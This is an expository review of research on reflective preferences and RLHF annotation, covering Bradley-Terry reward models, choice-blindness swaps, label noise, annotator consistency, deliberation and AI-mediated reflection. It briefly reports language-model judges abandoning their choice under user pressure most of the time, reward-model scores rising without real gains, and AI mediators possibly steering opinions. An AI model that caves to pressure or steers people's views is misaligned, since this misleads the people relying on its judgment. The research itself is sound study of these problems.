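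Another objection, from the philosopher David Enoch (quoted by a commenter on Gwern's summary), is that it is unclear why idealising should matter at all. We want a watch to have a good battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't make it wrong. Similarly, if a person's attitudes make things good for her, there is no obvious reason for her informed attitudes to count for more than her current ones.

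Sobel's example of the woman and her sweetheart suggests an answer. She wants a happy marriage to the man she imagines him to be, but the real marriage would be different. Better information tells her what she would actually be getting, even if what is good for her depends only on her own attitudes. This justifies correcting her beliefs about the marriage. It gives less reason to make her more intelligent, empathetic or consistent, because those changes may alter what she cares about rather than help her get it.

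An AI meant to serve actual people has reason to idealise their preferences only modestly. If someone wants a diamond and is about to choose the wrong box, it is usually safer to tell her where the diamond is than to act on what a much wiser version of her might want.

### Testing whether a change is an improvement

Yudkowsky observes that "not every change is an improvement". The accounts suggest four tests that could help researchers tell the difference.

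Researchers can test whether the new preference persists by asking again after the immediate effects of the task have worn off. They also need a control group, since ratings can drift without any reflection. Persistence alone is weak evidence that a preference is reflective, because prejudices and mistakes can last for years.

One test of a reflective preference is whether it stays the same when people think things through in a different order. Researchers can randomly vary which option, question or argument people consider first. If the groups end up with different preferences, at least some people's answers depend on the order. In the graduate's case, it is sensible to conclude that she has no settled preference between the jobs, however confident she feels.

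A reflective preference should rest on true beliefs about the options and, where they matter, about oneself. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone believes he wants to ban green shoes out of goodwill, but would change his mind if he saw how bitter he felt towards the people who wear them. But someone can be wrong about why she likes a poster without being wrong to like it, so researchers should check whether correcting the belief changes the preference.

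A changed preference is more likely to be reflective if the person endorses it when she knows how it arose. To test this, researchers can show her the answers she gave before and after thinking, explain what probably caused the change, and ask which she stands by. They should not rely on her memory of the earlier answer, because people often misremember their old opinions. Some people will also say whatever the researcher seems to want, so a comparison group could hear an equally long explanation unrelated to the change, to see how many revise their answers anyway.

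The last test comes closest to measuring what she would want on reflection, but it is easy to pass for bad reasons. Someone who has come to love the cat poster may approve of the writing task only because it led her to that poster. It would help to ask other people beforehand whether they would trust a preference formed that way.

Here is how the two earlier examples do on these tests.

| Test | Humorous poster chosen after writing reasons | Political opinion changed by a swapped answer |
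|---|---|---|
| Persists | Probably not, since satisfaction was lower weeks later | For at least a week, though some of the shift may be an artefact |
| Survives a different order | Unknown, but a different writing task led to different choices | Unknown, but the researchers chose the direction of the swap |
| Rests on true beliefs | Mixed: the reasons may describe the poster accurately without explaining the liking | No, if it depends on believing that the false answer was one's own |
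| Endorsed once explained | Unknown | Unknown |

The poster study gives fairly good evidence that writing reasons changed the choices without improving them on average, but it doesn't show whether each individual woman chose better or worse. A woman who took a cat poster may have noticed a joke in it that she went on enjoying, and other people's regret would give her no reason to go back to the Monet. To find out, researchers could have shown her all five posters again after 25 days, told her how the groups differed, and let her exchange hers.

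For the political answer, the most important test is whether the change depends on a false belief. Suppose a voter opposed a new tax, but researchers swapped her answer for one in favour of it, and she then argued that the tax would pay for better hospitals. When the researchers reveal the swap, she might say she was only trying to make sense of what she thought was her own answer, and go back to opposing the tax. In that case, her new opinion depended on the false belief that she had supported the tax, and her earlier answer deserves more weight.

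She might instead say that she had never thought about the hospitals before and now supports the tax. If she is right about where the money would go, and still agrees after hearing the best arguments against the tax, the swap is no longer a reason to dismiss her opinion, because she can judge the argument without the trick that led her to it. Her new answer would then have a better claim to be a reflective preference than her first.

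## Preference judgments collected to train AI systems

Researchers have to ask a person again to find out whether she stands by a changed preference. People who collect preferences to train language models usually ask only once. An annotator, someone paid or asked to judge AI outputs, reads two responses and picks the better one, and her choice becomes training data.

### How human choices train a language model

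Developers first train a language model to predict text. This makes it fluent, but it also learns to reproduce harmful and false things that people have written. RLHF is a common way to correct this. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides it into four steps:

1. Annotators compare outputs of the model and say which is better by some criterion, such as helpfulness.
2. If several annotators judged the same outputs, the developers combine their answers, for example by majority vote.
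3. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each output a score that fits these judgments.
4. They use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its outputs get higher scores.

Annotators can judge only a tiny share of what a language model might write. The reward model extends their judgments to everything else.

The third step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952. If *r*_A and *r*_B are the scores of two responses, the probability that an annotator chooses A is

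P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. Response A is short and practical, and response B is long and friendly. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the formula gives a 73% chance that the annotator will choose A. The chance would be 88% if A scored 2 points higher than B, and 50% if the scores were equal.

During training, the penalty for each choice is −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the response the annotator chose. When A's score is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.31 if she chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty. If 73 out of 100 annotators chose A, the total is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher than B's.

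The formula allows for random errors but gives each response only one score, so anyone who uses it assumes that a fixed value lies behind the choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, points out that developers usually go further and assume that it doesn't matter who answers or how the question is asked, so one judgment per pair is enough.

Suppose annotators compare a short answer with a longer one. When asked which is more useful, 73% choose the short answer, but only 27% do when asked which is nicer to read. If a developer pools equal numbers of both kinds of judgment, each answer wins half the time and they get equal scores, as if people had no preference, although they had a clear one under each question. If the developer asks only about usefulness, the short answer wins, and the developer can't tell from the data that asking which is nicer to read would have reversed the result.

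Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the choices. It uses the same formula, so it has the same problem.

### Swapped choices in an annotation task

Wu adapted the choice blindness experiments to test whether annotators keep track of their own choices. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. For half of the pairs, they then had to explain their choice on a page that showed only one response, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." Four of these pages showed the response they had rejected.

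Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%). Thirty-nine of the 50 participants never objected, although nine of them described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu also compared each explanation with both responses.

| What the participant wrote about | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% |
| The response originally chosen | 34.5% |
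| The response shown on the page | 21% |
| Neither in particular, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

The 21% are the best evidence of confabulation. One participant had chosen a response explaining how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. The page instead showed a response stating that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Wu suggests that the people in the 34.5% had some implicit memory of their choice, but they may simply have remembered it and not reread the page. They had settled on a reason less than a minute earlier and had no cause to suspect that the text had changed. If so, their preference was intact. Some pairs may also have been hard to tell apart, because the two responses needed to differ by only about a tenth of their text.

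The 91% figure shows that annotators are a weak safeguard when something else goes wrong, such as a software error that reverses labels, or when they have to check their own past work. It doesn't show that the labels in existing datasets are wrong, because ordinary annotation systems store the response an annotator clicks on without swapping it, and participants in this experiment made their choices before any swap took place. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, another widely used dataset, that went unnoticed until months after the dataset's release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

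Another of Wu's results is more relevant to the quality of real labels. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. However, this compares different people, who may have different tastes. Nobody judged the same pair twice, so the experiment didn't measure how stable any one annotator's preferences are.

Developers can also use language models as judges, but these have weaknesses too. Wu asked fifteen models to choose between responses, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine of the models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time when their earlier answer and reasons were still in the conversation. But when a user said the other response was much better and asked for a second look, the typical model gave up its choice 91% of the time. The tested models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5,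 are well behind the best models of late 2026, so newer judges may do better.

### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

To see how much wrong labels matter, Wu reversed a random share of the roughly 160,000 labels in the same dataset and trained reward models of two sizes on the result. The smaller had 86 million parameters and the larger 2 billion, both small by current standards. Wu then measured the reward margin, the average amount by which a model scores the preferred response above the rejected one, on comparisons not used in training. The smaller model's margin halved when 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved when 33% were.

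Accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score, barely changed. Developers commonly use it to check a reward model. The wine stain example shows why one measure can change while the other barely does. Suppose that 75% of annotators really prefer the short answer. Reversing a share *s* of the labels at random changes the share favoring the short answer to *s* + 0.75 × (1 − 2*s*), which shrinks the gap between the two answers' Bradley-Terry scores.

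| Labels reversed | Labels favouring the short answer | Score gap in the example | Accuracy lost by Wu's smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 1.10 | – |
| 10% | 70% | 0.85 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 65% | 0.62 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 60% | 0.41 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

In the example, the gap halves when about 23% of the labels are wrong, a rate between Wu's two results, but the short answer stays ahead until half of the labels are wrong. A smaller gap can therefore mean only that the reward model is less confident, with its ranking of responses unchanged.

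Reversing labels still did some damage. With 30% of the labels reversed, the smaller model ranked about a fifth of the pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels, although some of these differences would appear between any two training runs. Wu also had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and let each reward model pick the best. The benefit of picking shrank as more labels were reversed, and it disappeared at 50%. Even at 50%, the reward model's own scores rose as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement. The test measured quality using the reward model trained on the original labels, and no human checked the responses.

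The original labels were far from perfect even before any were reversed. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the annotators only about 63% of the time. If both groups were aiming at the same right answer and made independent mistakes equally often, each was wrong about a quarter of the time.

Random errors may be the wrong comparison, because people waver most over close calls. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels where the two responses' scores were closest, the signal nearly vanished. But reversing all of those labels probably exaggerates the harm of wavering, because an annotator who can't decide between two responses picks more or less at random, so about half of her answers will still match the original labels.

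### Sorting answers by what lies behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four kinds that need different treatment.

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task requires it | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment based on whatever is salient at the time | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
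| Measurement artifact | Confusion or careless reading | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a firm one | Train on it |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose to tell these apart by checking whether an annotator's answers stay consistent when researchers repeat a question later, reword it, show the two responses in the opposite order, or ask several questions about the same value. They acknowledge that these checks can miss differences in how annotators interpret a question. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will pass, although they are answering different questions.

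The researchers tried the first check on PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses. They found 44 cases where someone had scored the same response to the same prompt more than once and given scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

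We can't use these numbers to estimate how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers looked only at answers that had changed. The classification also depends heavily on their view of what people could plausibly care about. They judged that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes. That may be right, but a person's score for a greeting could also depend on what else she had just read, or on whether she took 50 or 100 to mean "fine".

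For rewording, they used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Three pairs of prompts made what the researchers considered the same request in different words. In 17% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. Two of the pairs show why this figure needs care:

| Pair of prompts | Average ratings | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
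|---|---|---|
| Tampering with a nuclear reactor | 80 and 65 | 24% |
| Looking for weaknesses in an app | 48 and 49 | 22% |

Individuals were about equally inconsistent on both pairs, but only the reactor wording changed the average. Averaging over many annotators would remove most of the inconsistency about the app but leave the 15-point difference between the reactor prompts. That difference may be reasonable, since one prompt asked how to ignore alarms and the other how to maximise power, and some people may have thought the first sounded more like sabotage.

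For the earlier result, in which 18.6% of harm verdicts flipped once the least consistent annotators were gone, the researchers measured inconsistency without using repeated answers. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected for randomly chosen prompts.

Suppose one annotator rates five prompts about self-harm at 90, 95, 90, 100 and 95. Another rates them at 10, 30, 60, 90 and 100, because the prompts range from a request for help to a request for dangerous instructions. If the expected variance is 900 for both, their inconsistency scores are 0.02 and 1.3. The second annotator counts as highly inconsistent, even if she would give the same ratings next week. She may just be better at telling the prompts apart.

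This could also help explain why the "consistent" annotators rated prompts as more harmful by 13 points on average. Someone who reacts strongly to a whole theme will give its prompts uniformly high ratings. The 18.6% figure shows that the choice of annotators affects the verdict, but not that the remaining annotators had more genuine preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether this kind of filtering produces better reward models.

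### Asking the same person again

People who have a preference may still change their answer when the question is hard. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that someone who values two responses equally will give different answers on two occasions half of the time. This falls to 21% when the responses' scores differ by 2, and to about 4% when they differ by 4. If people change their answers mainly on close calls, they may well have stable values. Changes on easy questions are better evidence that stable values are missing.

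Two studies of moral judgments allow this comparison. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), people decided which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. The analysis of the larger of its two experiments covered 52 people, who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 choices, and six of them came up twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order.

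When nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, people gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time. For the three controversial pairs, this fell to between 86% and 88%. People were also 99% stable on one pair that differed in all five respects, so the number of differences between the patients does not explain why people changed their answers. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to factors such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list. Among the controversial pairs, people changed their answers more when the two patients were nearly equal under these weights.

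Haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistent answers either. On one controversial pair, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. They were therefore more likely to have found the choice difficult than to have been careless. This doesn't show that thinking for longer made their answers less stable, because a difficult choice would make people both slower and less consistent.

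Most of the same team then ran a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), in which 404 people each completed three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated choices between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the choice. Changes were again more common when the trade-offs were harder.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session to see whether the person's way of deciding had changed. They split people at the median by how often their answers to repeated questions changed and, separately, by how much their models changed.

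| Repeated answers | Model of the person's choices | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on fewer features |
| Stable | Changing | 49 | Relied on fewer features, but started with more |
| Changing | Stable | 55 | Went on using many features |
| Changing | Changing | 153 | Used many features, with shifting weights |

The people in the first two rows simplified their reasoning. Someone might begin by weighing all eight facts about each patient and end by deciding mainly on years of life gained. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. She may have worked out what matters to her, in which case an AI system should follow her later choices. She may instead have been tired and taken a shortcut, in which case her earlier choices deserve more weight. Her choices look the same either way, so the researchers would need to ask for her reasons,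 which people don't always report accurately.

The results for people in the last row are harder to interpret. The researchers note that the weights in their models kept shifting, but their measure adds up the changes from each session to the next, so it can only go up. Random slips would also produce different weights each time, even if the person's values never changed. The models' prediction errors are better evidence of real change. When the researchers trained a model on one session of a person's choices, its errors in this group generally increased over time, whereas pure noise at a constant rate would make the model equally inaccurate throughout. Still, the errors would also increase if people became more careless.

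Instability makes people harder to predict. Models trained on a single person's choices had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for the last group than for the first. For a language model trained on everyone's choices together, the difference was 5 points.

These studies suggest that people often change their answers because the question is hard rather than because they have no preference. This is only partly reassuring for developers, who can't leave out close calls because, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, those are also the most informative about how someone trades one value against another. The participants were members of the public judging imaginary patients. Annotators who compare chatbot responses may change their answers more or less often than they did, but we can't tell which from either study.

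### How training and wording change the labels

The people who run an annotation task can change an annotator's answers even if her goals stay the same. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) did this deliberately in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a computer game in which a vehicle moves around a grid. The vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 points for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules and then compared short clips of the vehicle's route.

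People can sensibly judge a clip by the points earned during it or by the quality of the decisions it shows. One route might earn more points by picking up several coins while going the wrong way, even though another that picks up nothing and heads straight for the destination shows better decisions. The researchers taught ten people to judge by points and another ten to judge by decisions. Compared with a control group, both groups' choices moved towards the rule they had learned.

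In another experiment, the researchers changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices towards the points rule, but the effect was small. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question meant to encourage a third way of judging significantly shifted people towards judging by decisions instead. So wording can affect choices, but the effect isn't easy to predict.

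These results are tentative because each group had only nine or ten people. The statistical tests also seem to treat each person's many choices as independent, which makes the effects look more certain than they are. The first result is not surprising, since people who have just learned a rule tend to use it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this influence as useful. If the reward model's formula assumes that people judge by decisions, developers can get better results by asking people to judge that way. The researchers could check this in the game because they had set the goal themselves, and most of the interventions produced reward models that led to good play more often. Chatbot developers have no such check. If they train annotators to prefer shorter answers, the labels will become more consistent and the reward model will fit them better, whether or not users want shorter answers.

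In some studies, people changed their answers because they knew they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm they approved of. Such an answer may be sincere and carefully considered, but it isn't a report of which response the person liked.

### What the annotators are there to do

How much any of this matters depends on why developers are asking. Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can have.

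Annotators can apply the designers' standards to cases the designers have no time to judge. OpenAI acknowledged this in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences". The company tended to reject annotator applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time.

Annotators can also provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Coyne cites a 2022 paper in which Anthropic mostly let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd.

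Finally, they can have authority, like members of a "mini-legislature" whose decisions count because they represent the public. Coyne thinks this requires a random or representative group and a company that has agreed to follow the group's decisions.

The same changed answer calls for a different response in each role. The questions below are based on Coyne's examples.

| Role | Question | What a changed answer may mean | What developers could do |
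|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | The instructions don't cover this case | Decide the case and clarify the instructions |
| Evidence about facts | Is this dose of a medicine correct? | At least one answer is wrong | Check with experts |
| Evidence about a community | Are these lyrics offensive? | The person is torn, or has only a weak view | Record the uncertainty |
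| Authority | Should the chatbot take a side in a political controversy? | The person has changed her mind | Let her reconsider, and count her final answer |

Designers who want annotators to apply company policy rather than their own preferences can reasonably train them and remove those who keep departing from the policy. For factual questions, asking more people helps if their mistakes are independent. If each of nine annotators has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. But if a misleading question lowers each annotator's chance to 45%, the majority will be right only about 38% of the time, and adding more annotators will lower that further.

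When developers want to know what a community thinks, removing people who waver distorts the result. If a third of the public can't decide whether some lyrics are offensive, their indecision is part of what the developers want to know. It would be misleading to report the majority view among the rest as the community's standard.

Removing people is even harder to justify if they have authority. Voters don't lose their vote for changing their minds. Training people towards a particular answer is also inappropriate, since Coyne argues that their authority depends on their independence from the designers. If the result depends on how the question is worded, whoever writes it has taken part of the decision away from the public. Developers could reduce this problem by having different people answer differently worded versions, or by giving everyone time to hear the arguments before deciding.

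Annotators often don't know which role they have. Coyne notes that OpenAI's instructions asked them to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying whether to go by company policy, public opinion or their own views. This may partly explain why annotators often disagree. It could also make a single annotator look inconsistent. If she rejects a crude joke on Monday because she thinks the company would, and accepts it on Thursday because she finds it funny, her labels conflict even though neither her taste nor her view of what the company wants has changed.

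## Methods that ask people to reflect before an AI learns from them

Annotators who compare chatbot responses usually get no help working out what they want. Some researchers think an AI would learn more if people thought about this first, with help from a language model or from one another. But such help may also change what people want.

### A dialogue that becomes the reward model

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, a system that learns a separate reward model for each person. In their first study, participants watched four agents, each with its own orchard, share a small grid of apples and garbage. Participants had to teach the system to recognize when the blue agent was behaving respectfully.

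1. The system groups similar clips of the blue agent's behaviour and shows the participant a typical clip from each group.
2. She says whether the agent was respectful in each clip, and why.
3. A language model uses her comments to guess which features she is judging by, and suggests others. It might guess that she wants the agent to stay in its own orchard, for example, and ask whether picking up garbage matters too.
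4. She says which of these features matter to her. If this changes her idea of respect, she goes back and revises her comments.
5. The language model judges some new clips, and she explains her view of the one it is least sure about.
6. The whole conversation becomes the reward model. To score a new clip, a language model reads the conversation and a description of the clip, and labels the clip "respectful" or "disrespectful".

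In step 5, the system measures uncertainty as

*U* = 1 − |*p* − *q*|,

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the language model gives to the two labels. A clip with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an uncertainty of 0.2, while one with 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.9, so the system would ask about the second clip.

Twenty-one people took part in this study, and nine others used the system to teach a self-driving car whom to spare in an unavoidable accident. After the dialogue, each person labelled 50 scenarios. Blair and colleagues compared the system with a language model given people's explained examples but no reflective dialogue. They also trained small neural networks on the labels.

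| How the model learned | Respectful agent | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explained examples only | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network, 30 labels from the same person | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network, 30 labels from every person | 48% | 77% |

The percentages show how often each model correctly predicted a person's labels, adjusted in the first study so that guessing would score 50%. The dialogue improved accuracy by 9 percentage points in the first study (95% confidence interval 5 to 13) and 12 in the second (4 to 27).

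Labelling was sometimes a better use of people's time than dialogue. In the car study, a neural network trained on 30 labelled scenarios was more accurate than a model given an 18-minute conversation, and participants could have labelled that many in about seven minutes at their average pace. The network had an advantage because the researchers had already reduced each accident to 26 numbers. Dialogue did better in the first study, where people disagreed more about what mattered. One participant judged respect only by whether agents stayed in their own orchards, while three others each used seven features. The system ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model now, so a current one might do better with either kind of information.

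### Whether the dialogue uncovered preferences or created them

Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection helps people communicate their preferences. But participants labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue, so the system may have been predicting preferences that the dialogue had just created.

Suppose a participant starts with one rule, that the agent should stay in its own orchard. The language model asks about garbage, and she decides that a respectful agent should also clean up. This changes her label for 4 of 20 test clips. A model given only her original rule now predicts 16 of the 20 labels correctly (80%), while a model also given the dialogue predicts all 20. If she had labelled the clips before the dialogue, the first model would have scored 100% and the second 80%. The dialogue would improve predictions of her later labels by 20 points, but this wouldn't show that it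 had uncovered a view she already held.

The interviews suggest that this sometimes happened, as several participants revised their definition of respect after seeing the language model's suggestions. However, only 7 of the 21 people in the first study and 1 of the 9 in the car study went back to revise their comments. Since the gain was at least as large in the car study, changed preferences probably don't explain all of it. This is weak evidence because the car study had only nine people, and people don't always notice that their views have changed.

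A better test would have people label the same scenarios before and after the dialogue, and compare them with a group that spent the time on something unrelated. If the dialogue also made the model better at predicting the earlier labels, the dialogue must have brought out preferences people already had.

### Methods that need less explanation

People may not need to explain their preferences at length, or at all. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 people in the United States to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then to write instructions for an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.5, that would choose lotteries for them. The participants then made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to check the agent's predictions.

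| What the agent knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two informative choices were enough to match the written instructions. An easy choice, such as one where nearly everybody prefers the same lottery, reveals little about the person. Choices had only a small advantage over instructions, about 0.4 of a choice out of 13. Even with no information about the person, the agent was right about two-thirds of the time.

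Choices also weren't better for everyone. They gave more accurate predictions than instructions for 46% of people and less accurate ones for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Ellis and Huang asked people whether to give the agent their choices or their instructions. Among those for whom accuracy differed, 56% picked the more accurate option, which is not significantly better than chance. So letting people decide how an AI learns about them doesn't ensure that they pick the more accurate method.

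People's main problem seems to have been putting their preferences into words, since the AI-written instructions did about as well as the choices themselves. This fits research on reasons analysis, where people gave whichever reasons were easiest to express.

The test favours choices in one way, because it scores predictions against more choices. If someone keeps making a mistake that she would correct once she saw it, her past choices will help the agent repeat it. Her instructions may describe what she would want on reflection and still score worse. But the test also favours instructions in another way, because everyone wrote them before making the final choices and may have tried to follow them.

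Developers could give an agent both people's choices and their instructions, but the agent then has to handle conflicts between them. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. A developer who picks a model may therefore be unknowingly deciding how much weight people's instructions get relative to their choices.

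Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, combine choices with a small amount of explanation. If someone picks *The Color Purple* over the parody *Meet the Spartans*, she might want an emotional film, a historical one, or just not a parody. A language model lists reasons for choosing each option in many such pairs, then condenses them into ten named features, such as emotional depth and historical authenticity. After each choice, the system shows the person what it would infer about three of these features, and she can correct it.

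The researchers tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. One group only chose, a second could also confirm or remove each inference, and a third could change it on a five-step scale from wanting to skip such films to loving them.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named features instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
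| Adding the option to confirm or remove inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding the five-step scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Most of the benefit came from sensible features, which required no explanation from participants. Corrections helped most when the system had seen only a few choices. All the gains were statistically significant, but confirming or removing inferences did not improve predictions about films.

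People still preferred the summaries of their film tastes that used these corrections, by about one point on a six-point scale. The comparison is a little rough, because the researchers retuned the models before measuring accuracy but couldn't retune the summaries that people had already seen. But it suggests that people may endorse a description of their preferences even when it predicts their choices no better.

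Some of the accuracy gains may have the same problem as the gains Blair and colleagues found. A person who has just confirmed that she loves emotional films might choose the more emotional one next time, to be consistent. The system would then become more accurate partly because her choices had changed.

### Deliberating in a group

A deliberative poll is meant to estimate what the public would think if people had the time and information to consider an issue properly. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), which uses such polls as a benchmark for how chatbots influence opinion, the political scientist James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, then take the survey again.

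In 2023, Stanford researchers and Meta held a deliberative poll on policies for generative AI. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) compared 1,529 people who took part in the poll's online discussions with 1,094 who only answered its two surveys. The organisers had assigned people to these groups at random. Each survey had 44 questions, which people answered on a scale from 0 to 10.

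To measure how much opinions had changed, Goyal and colleagues looked at every pair of participants and checked whether the one who had agreed more with a proposal at first still did so at the end. They used Kendall's rank correlation,

τ = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs that swapped.

For the typical question, τ was 0.33 among discussion participants and 0.39 in the control group. This means that 34% of pairs swapped among participants, compared with 31% in the control group. Without a control group, the organisers might have attributed to the discussions a great deal of change that would have happened anyway. A similar poll in 2022, with more than 12,000 people including controls, found a difference of about the same size.

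Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra swaps reflect genuine reconsideration, though they could also come from noisier second answers. Noise alone would usually increase the variance of the answers. In 2023, variance fell by 9.3% after discussion, compared with 5.8% in the control group, but in 2022 it fell slightly less with discussion than without it, so this evidence is mixed. Both analyses also cover only people who completed both surveys, and those willing to sit through several discussions may be unusual.

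The clearest difference was in the share of "no opinion" answers, which fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among people who deliberated and stayed at about 8% in the control group. Some people probably formed an opinion during the discussions, but others may have felt less able to admit they had none.

An AI can also do some of the mediating. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many statements that might express their common ground. A reward model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system treats these rankings as votes to pick a winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

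*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people, who preferred the AI's statements to ones that human mediators had written. Participants often changed their views, and their groups ended up less divided. In a control condition, people only shared their opinions with one another, and their groups did not become less divided. The reduction in division therefore seems to depend on the mediation rather than on learning what others think.

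This is useful for finding a statement that a group can accept, but less so for finding out what each person prefers. Two people may accept the same vague statement about the voting age but want opposite laws. The mediator can also change how much weight each side's opinions get. Tessler and colleagues report that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to each group's size, but the revised ones gave the minority too much weight.

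### When an AI steers the reflection

In both the Habermas Machine and the dialogue system of Blair and colleagues, a language model selects which considerations people see, so it can influence people's views without arguing for anything. If it gives every participant a question about garbage and none about waiting one's turn, more participants will probably conclude that respect involves tidiness.

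In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested an AI instructed to stay neutral while helping people separate what they knew from what they assumed and consider how opponents might reason. In the experiment, 1,173 Americans read about a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, and rated it on a seven-point scale. Each then spent seven minutes talking to the AI, answering similar questions in writing, or watching an unrelated video. After rating the policy again, they discussed it in groups of three and gave a final rating.

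| | Talked to the AI | Wrote alone | Watched a video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Average change before the discussion | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average change from first to final rating | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The share of people who changed their rating was about 13 percentage points higher after talking to the AI than after watching the video, so the AI had an effect. But more than half of those who changed after talking to the AI would probably have changed after the video too. Writing alone made people's positions slightly more extreme than watching the video did, possibly because people who reflect on their own tend to look for arguments that support what they already think.

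Li and colleagues argue that the AI did not systematically steer people, because by the end all three groups had moved by about the same amount, with no difference in direction. This is somewhat reassuring, but the group discussion could have cancelled out an earlier push from the AI. Averages can also hide steering that moves some people one way and others the opposite way. Ordinary chatbots, which aren't told to stay neutral, might steer more.

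The groups that had talked to the AI also had better discussions, scoring 0.31 standard deviations higher on a standard index of quality. The same language model that had guided the reflection scored the discussions, although the researchers checked a sample of its scores against human judgment. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which an AI assistant that suggested messages improved political conversations without changing people's policy positions.

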